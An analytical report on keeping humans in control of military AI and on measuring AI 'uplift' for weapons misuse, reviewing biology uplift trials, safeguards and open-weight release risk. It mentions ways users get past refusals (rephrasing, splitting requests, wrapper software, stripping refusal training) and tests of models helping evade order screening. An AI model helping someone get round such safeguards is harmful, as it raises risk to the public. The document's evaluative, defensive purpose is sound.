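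Two months later, China accepted a narrower commitment. After President Biden met President Xi in Lima, the White House said in a statement that the two leaders had "affirmed the need to maintain human control" over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that the official Chinese summary made the same point. Both governments had therefore put the principle in writing, but not in a treaty.

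ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications. Such a channel could address the problem in Payne's games, where no model told its opponent about an accident. It would help only if officials used it quickly and the other side believed them.

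Presidents Trump and Xi discussed military AI again in Shenzhen that November. The main account of what they agreed comes from a television interview with the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports him saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". Unlike the 2024 commitment, which the White House issued as an official statement, these were one official's spoken remarks.

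Bessent's version covers more than the 2024 statement, which concerned only nuclear weapons, but it requires less, because a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, for example by approving a recommendation with no time to examine it. Bessent's version also does not specify which actions count as major. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how the understanding will work in practice.

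A strict rule about the launch decision would not cover most uses of planning software. A program could still classify an alarm as real or false, predict the rival's next move and choose which options a president sees. If it reported an incoming attack and offered three forms of retaliation but no option to wait, the president would formally control the decision but see only the options the program had selected.

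## Misuse by individuals and small groups

Governments can agree to keep people in control of weapons, but such agreements do not bind a lone attacker. The models that help a military staff compare options can also help a private user organise a long project. *Uplift* is the increase in a person's ability to do harm from using an AI system, compared with using other available help such as a search engine. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that researchers outside AI safety also use the word for harmless gains in performance. Most of the measured evidence on misuse concerns biological weapons, where a single success could do enormous damage.

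### When planning is the bottleneck

A harmful project needs a plan, but it also needs knowledge, money and materials, practical skill, and secrecy. If each of these five needs has some probability of being met once the earlier ones have been met, the chance that the whole project succeeds is the product of the five probabilities. The numbers below are invented and do not describe any real weapon.

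| Stage | Project A | Project B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Planning | 80% | 2.5% |
| Knowledge | 80% | 80% |
| Money and materials | 50% | 50% |
| Practical work | 2.5% | 80% |
| Secrecy | 50% | 50% |
| Whole project | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Whole project with perfect planning | 0.5% | 16% |

Projects A and B each start with a 1 in 250 chance of success. The planning stage has an 80 per cent chance of succeeding in project A and a 2.5 per cent chance in project B. Making a stage certain to succeed multiplies the project's overall chance by 1/p, where p is the stage's original probability of success. An adviser who never made a planning mistake would therefore multiply project A's chance by 1.25, to 1 in 200, and project B's by 40, to about 1 in 6. An attack on a computer network can resemble project B, because the program that makes the plan can also carry out the steps. Much of the debate about biology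 is over whether its misuse resembles project A.

An assistant that answers questions throughout a project may help with more than the plan. If it raised each of project A's five probabilities by a fifth, the overall chance of success would rise from 0.4 per cent to about 1 per cent, twice what perfect planning alone achieves. The stages also affect one another. If each month of work carries a 5 per cent risk of discovery, a two-year project has a 29 per cent chance of staying secret and a one-year project has a 54 per cent chance, so advice that saves a year of failed attempts also makes discovery less likely. If encouraging advice also led ten times as many people to start project A, the expected number of successes would rise tenfold, even if nobody became more capable.

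### How an uplift study works

People who choose to use AI may be more skilled or more motivated than people who don't, so comparing the two would be misleading. An uplift study instead assigns participants at random. One group gets a language model and the internet, and a control group gets only the internet. Experts score the results, ideally without knowing which group produced them. If the groups are large, differences in ability roughly even out, and researchers can attribute the remaining gap in scores to the model.

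These studies usually report a *p-value*, the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the model made no difference. By convention, a result is "significant" if this chance is below 5 per cent. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero.

Most studies score written plans, because no researcher can let participants build a weapon. A few have people carry out harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills. In the truck example, a study of written plans would test whether someone can write "load, drive, unload", and a laboratory study would test whether they can drive the truck.

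### Scores for written plans

In the best-known early study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), the research organisation RAND had teams play attackers and plan a biological attack with or without a language model. Across the 15 teams, plans written with and without a model did not differ significantly in quality (p = 0.64), according to a summary in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). A study this small could have detected only a large effect, and the models dated from the summer of 2023, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

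OpenAI also found no significant effect in a study of written answers from the same period, but Walsh (2024) pointed out that the result would have been significant without a statistical correction for testing several outcomes. A researcher who tests ten independent outcomes at the 5 per cent level has a 40 per cent chance of at least one false alarm, so the correction requires stronger evidence for each outcome.

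Human uplift trials remained rare. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists seven AI developers, of which only Anthropic had reported one. The groups in Anthropic's trial had 8 to 10 people, who spent up to two days on a plan.

In a much larger study, Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenarios. Some participants worked only without the model, some had it from the start, and others planned without it and then revised their plans with it the next day. This design separates the model's help in creating a plan from its help in improving one. The graders did not know who had used the model.

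The researchers counted uplift as material only if the model raised some score significantly, and by at least a tenth of the scale, in both comparisons. Only the radiological scenario met this test, and the biological one showed the least uplift. Yet experts judged the model's instruction to be at expert level in 19 to 69 per cent of cases across the four categories. Expert-sounding instructions are therefore weak evidence of uplift, because people with a search engine may do almost as well. The test is strict, since a model that greatly helped people create plans but not revise them would not meet it.

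Gains are much larger on short questions. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts with only the internet took four of the tests, and the assisted novices beat them on three. The models alone often scored higher than the assisted novices, so the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5 per cent without the models and 17 per cent with them, so assisted novices still got most of the answers wrong. The study did not include any laboratory work.

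### Novices in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, measured practical work directly. Their organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave them an equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. The participants worked alone, without being taught the techniques, on five tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. About half could use the best models of mid-2025 with the safety filters switched off. The staff who tested the samples did not know whose they were.

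Four of the 77 people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference was not significant. The clearest benefit was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the assisted group succeeded, compared with 55 per cent of the control group. The assisted group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62.

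The study was too small to be conclusive because far fewer people finished than expected. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. At the control group's actual rate, the study had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Still, these models seem unlikely to have an effect as large as the fourfold gain on computer problems. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because video shows hand movements better than text.

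Poor manual skill may explain fewer of the failures than it first seemed to. In one task, participants could do one step entirely on a computer, choosing the right items from a supplied list. According to the original records, 56 people in the assisted group chose correctly but only 12 of them finished the task, which implied a success rate of 21 per cent for the hands-on part. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and RAND, used the laboratory notebooks to show that only 29 had used both the right items and the right method in their last attempt. The success rate for the hands-on part was therefore up to 12 in 29, or 41 per cent.

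Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models, and Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make these mistakes. Their 41 per cent may be too optimistic for novices in general, because people who got the computer step right may also have been more careful at the bench. Even so, the 2025 trial is a poor guide to current models, because some of the failures blamed on practical skill, which improves slowly, were due to the quality of advice, which has improved quickly.

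Participants who succeeded in this trial would still have been far from making a weapon. The organisers supplied the laboratory and its materials, and participants had no need to hide. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the study with a twofold increase in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. This smaller increase is what we would expect from the chain model if laboratory skill is only one of several obstacles.

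### Trained scientists with stronger models

The developers' own recent trials have used stronger models and more skilled people. Anthropic's April 2026 system card (safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a virus. Graders looked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure.

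| Help available | People or runs | Average critical failures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The Mythos Preview group also did significantly better than a control group of six people with only the internet. No one wrote a complete protocol, and even the best had two critical failures, so none would have worked if followed exactly, whichever model had helped. The improvement would matter to someone able to recognise and repair the remaining mistakes. Mythos Preview did about as well alone as with a biologist, which suggests the biologists caught few of its errors. The groups were too small to rank the older models reliably, and the Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days, while the others had three.

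Anthropic stresses that someone with a perfect protocol would still be far from carrying it out, because the work is difficult for experts. In a second trial, ten biologists each designed a larger catastrophic scenario, and graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed.

In June, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with five teams of three, each with a biologist, an operations expert and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift on most steps, but all of their plans had critical gaps. In a separate chemistry trial, seven chemists with the model did significantly better than three with only the internet, but the company judged that their plans still relied on untested physics and faced problems of scale that the model could not solve.

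In an exercise with a beneficial goal, six biologists, each paired with an expert in language models, designed ways to protect a crop from disease. Two of the three teams led by generalists beat all three led by specialists. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, and the teams did it in 16 hours. With only six teams, generalists would take the top two places by chance one time in five, so the ranking is weak evidence that the model can replace a specialist. The time saving is harder to dismiss, although it rests on the graders' estimates and the trial again measured only written work.

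### How strong a barrier practical skill is

One view is that a model can remove much of the remaining difficulty by guiding a project throughout. Anthropic argues that when someone gets stuck, an advanced model, unlike a website, could help in real time by interpreting results and supplying *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people rarely write down. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) adds that the term covers very different abilities. A beginner can learn basic hands-on techniques within weeks, but diagnosing an undocumented failure may take years of experience. The paper cites the 131,500 biology degrees awarded in the United States in 2022 as evidence that basic competence is common, and concludes that inexperience is a weak defence.

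The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half the control group learned to grow cells without a teacher or a language model, which the researchers had expected to be hard. But about 94 per cent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks, even with eight weeks, free materials and a working laboratory. Students who earn degrees also have teachers who notice their mistakes. A model could do some of this if its advice is right and the user describes the problem accurately, which is difficult for someone who does not know what to look for.

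The opposing view is that physical work and the risk of discovery will stop most attackers, however good their plans are. There is reasonable evidence that physical work stops most novices using older models, but the effect of the risk of discovery is largely untested. Gupta and colleagues had specialists estimate the chance that police would interrupt each plan, but no uplift trial can expose its participants to a real investigation. A model might help an attacker avoid attention, but its logs might also lead to their discovery.

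Trials of novices also leave out the people closest to success. In the chain model, a trained scientist is already likely to succeed at the practical stage, so better planning or specialist knowledge could raise their overall chance of success by much more than a novice's. There are far fewer such people, and most do not want to harm anyone. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* calls for new studies of expert uplift and notes that nobody knows whether current trials overestimate or underestimate real effects.

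### Safeguards on models and materials

GovAI recommends that developers build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need. The most familiar safeguard is refusal, in which training or a separate filter stops a model from answering dangerous requests. After the radiological result, Amazon retrained its model and updated its filter, and a repeat of the study no longer found material uplift. But in the mid-2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting risk-relevant information despite the safeguards.

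A model that refuses dangerous requests must also answer legitimate scientific ones. *BioTIER* (2026) introduces a test of both, with 398 requests that a model should refuse and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. Single requests are easier to handle than a determined user, who can rephrase a question or split a project into parts that look harmless. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also warns that software built around a model can let users get help that the model alone would refuse to give.

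Account checks and monitoring can catch patterns that no single request reveals. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that the company blocked scientists whose use of Claude could have supported weapons development. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, puts the number of cases at five and objects that the law would not have required Anthropic to act. The cases show that monitoring can find worrying work by trained people, but they do not show whether any of them intended an attack or how many others went unnoticed. Developers can also restrict access, as Anthropic does with its Mythos models.

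Suppliers provide a separate check by screening orders for dangerous materials and verifying their customers. Developers test whether models can help a buyer evade this screening, with mixed results. Claude Mythos 5 produced a usable design that passed at least one screening method for 2 of 10 targets. These tests use simulated orders, so they do not show what a real supplier would accept, but they are a reason to keep improving the screening. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that proposes nine layers of defence. According to the analysis, cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, while a state mostly has to be deterred.

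### The problem of openly released models

If refusal, account checks, restricted access and screening of orders each independently stopped half of all attempts, one attempt in 16 would get past all four. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusal training faces only the screening of orders, so half of their attempts would get through. The developer cannot see what that person asks and has no account to close.

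Open models also differ in the safeguards they start with. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares 13 of them on the BioTIER test. The best refused 77 per cent of the high-risk requests, Reflection's own model Beam refused 65 per cent and another refused 61 per cent. None of the other ten refused more than 36 per cent. All 13 answered at least 97 per cent of the harmless requests, so a model can refuse more high-risk requests and still answer nearly all harmless ones.

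Before releasing Beam, Reflection had 20 novices spend five hours planning the laboratory reconstruction of a historical pandemic virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model that was already available. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Beam users averaged 0.4 and Kimi users averaged 6.6, but one person who scored 56 accounted for most of the Kimi total. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helped novices.

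That conclusion goes further than the trial allows. The trial had no control group using only the internet, so it could compare the two models with each other but could not measure the uplift from either. The median of zero also does not show how well the best users did, and an attack needs only one capable user. Even if all ten users of a model had failed completely, the true success rate could plausibly have been as high as 26 per cent. Finally, the trial scored written plans, which nobody tried to carry out.

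Reflection's main argument for release is about *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what is already available. If an attacker can download Kimi K3 today, withholding a similar model protects almost nobody and denies researchers a useful tool. This argument is persuasive for a single release, but each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If every release were 10 per cent more helpful to an attacker than the one before, each increase would look small, but after ten releases the help would be 2.6 times as great. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do with the internet alone, would reveal that growth. For this kind of assessment, Anthropic measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, although a fixed baseline cannot by itself stop another developer from releasing the next model.
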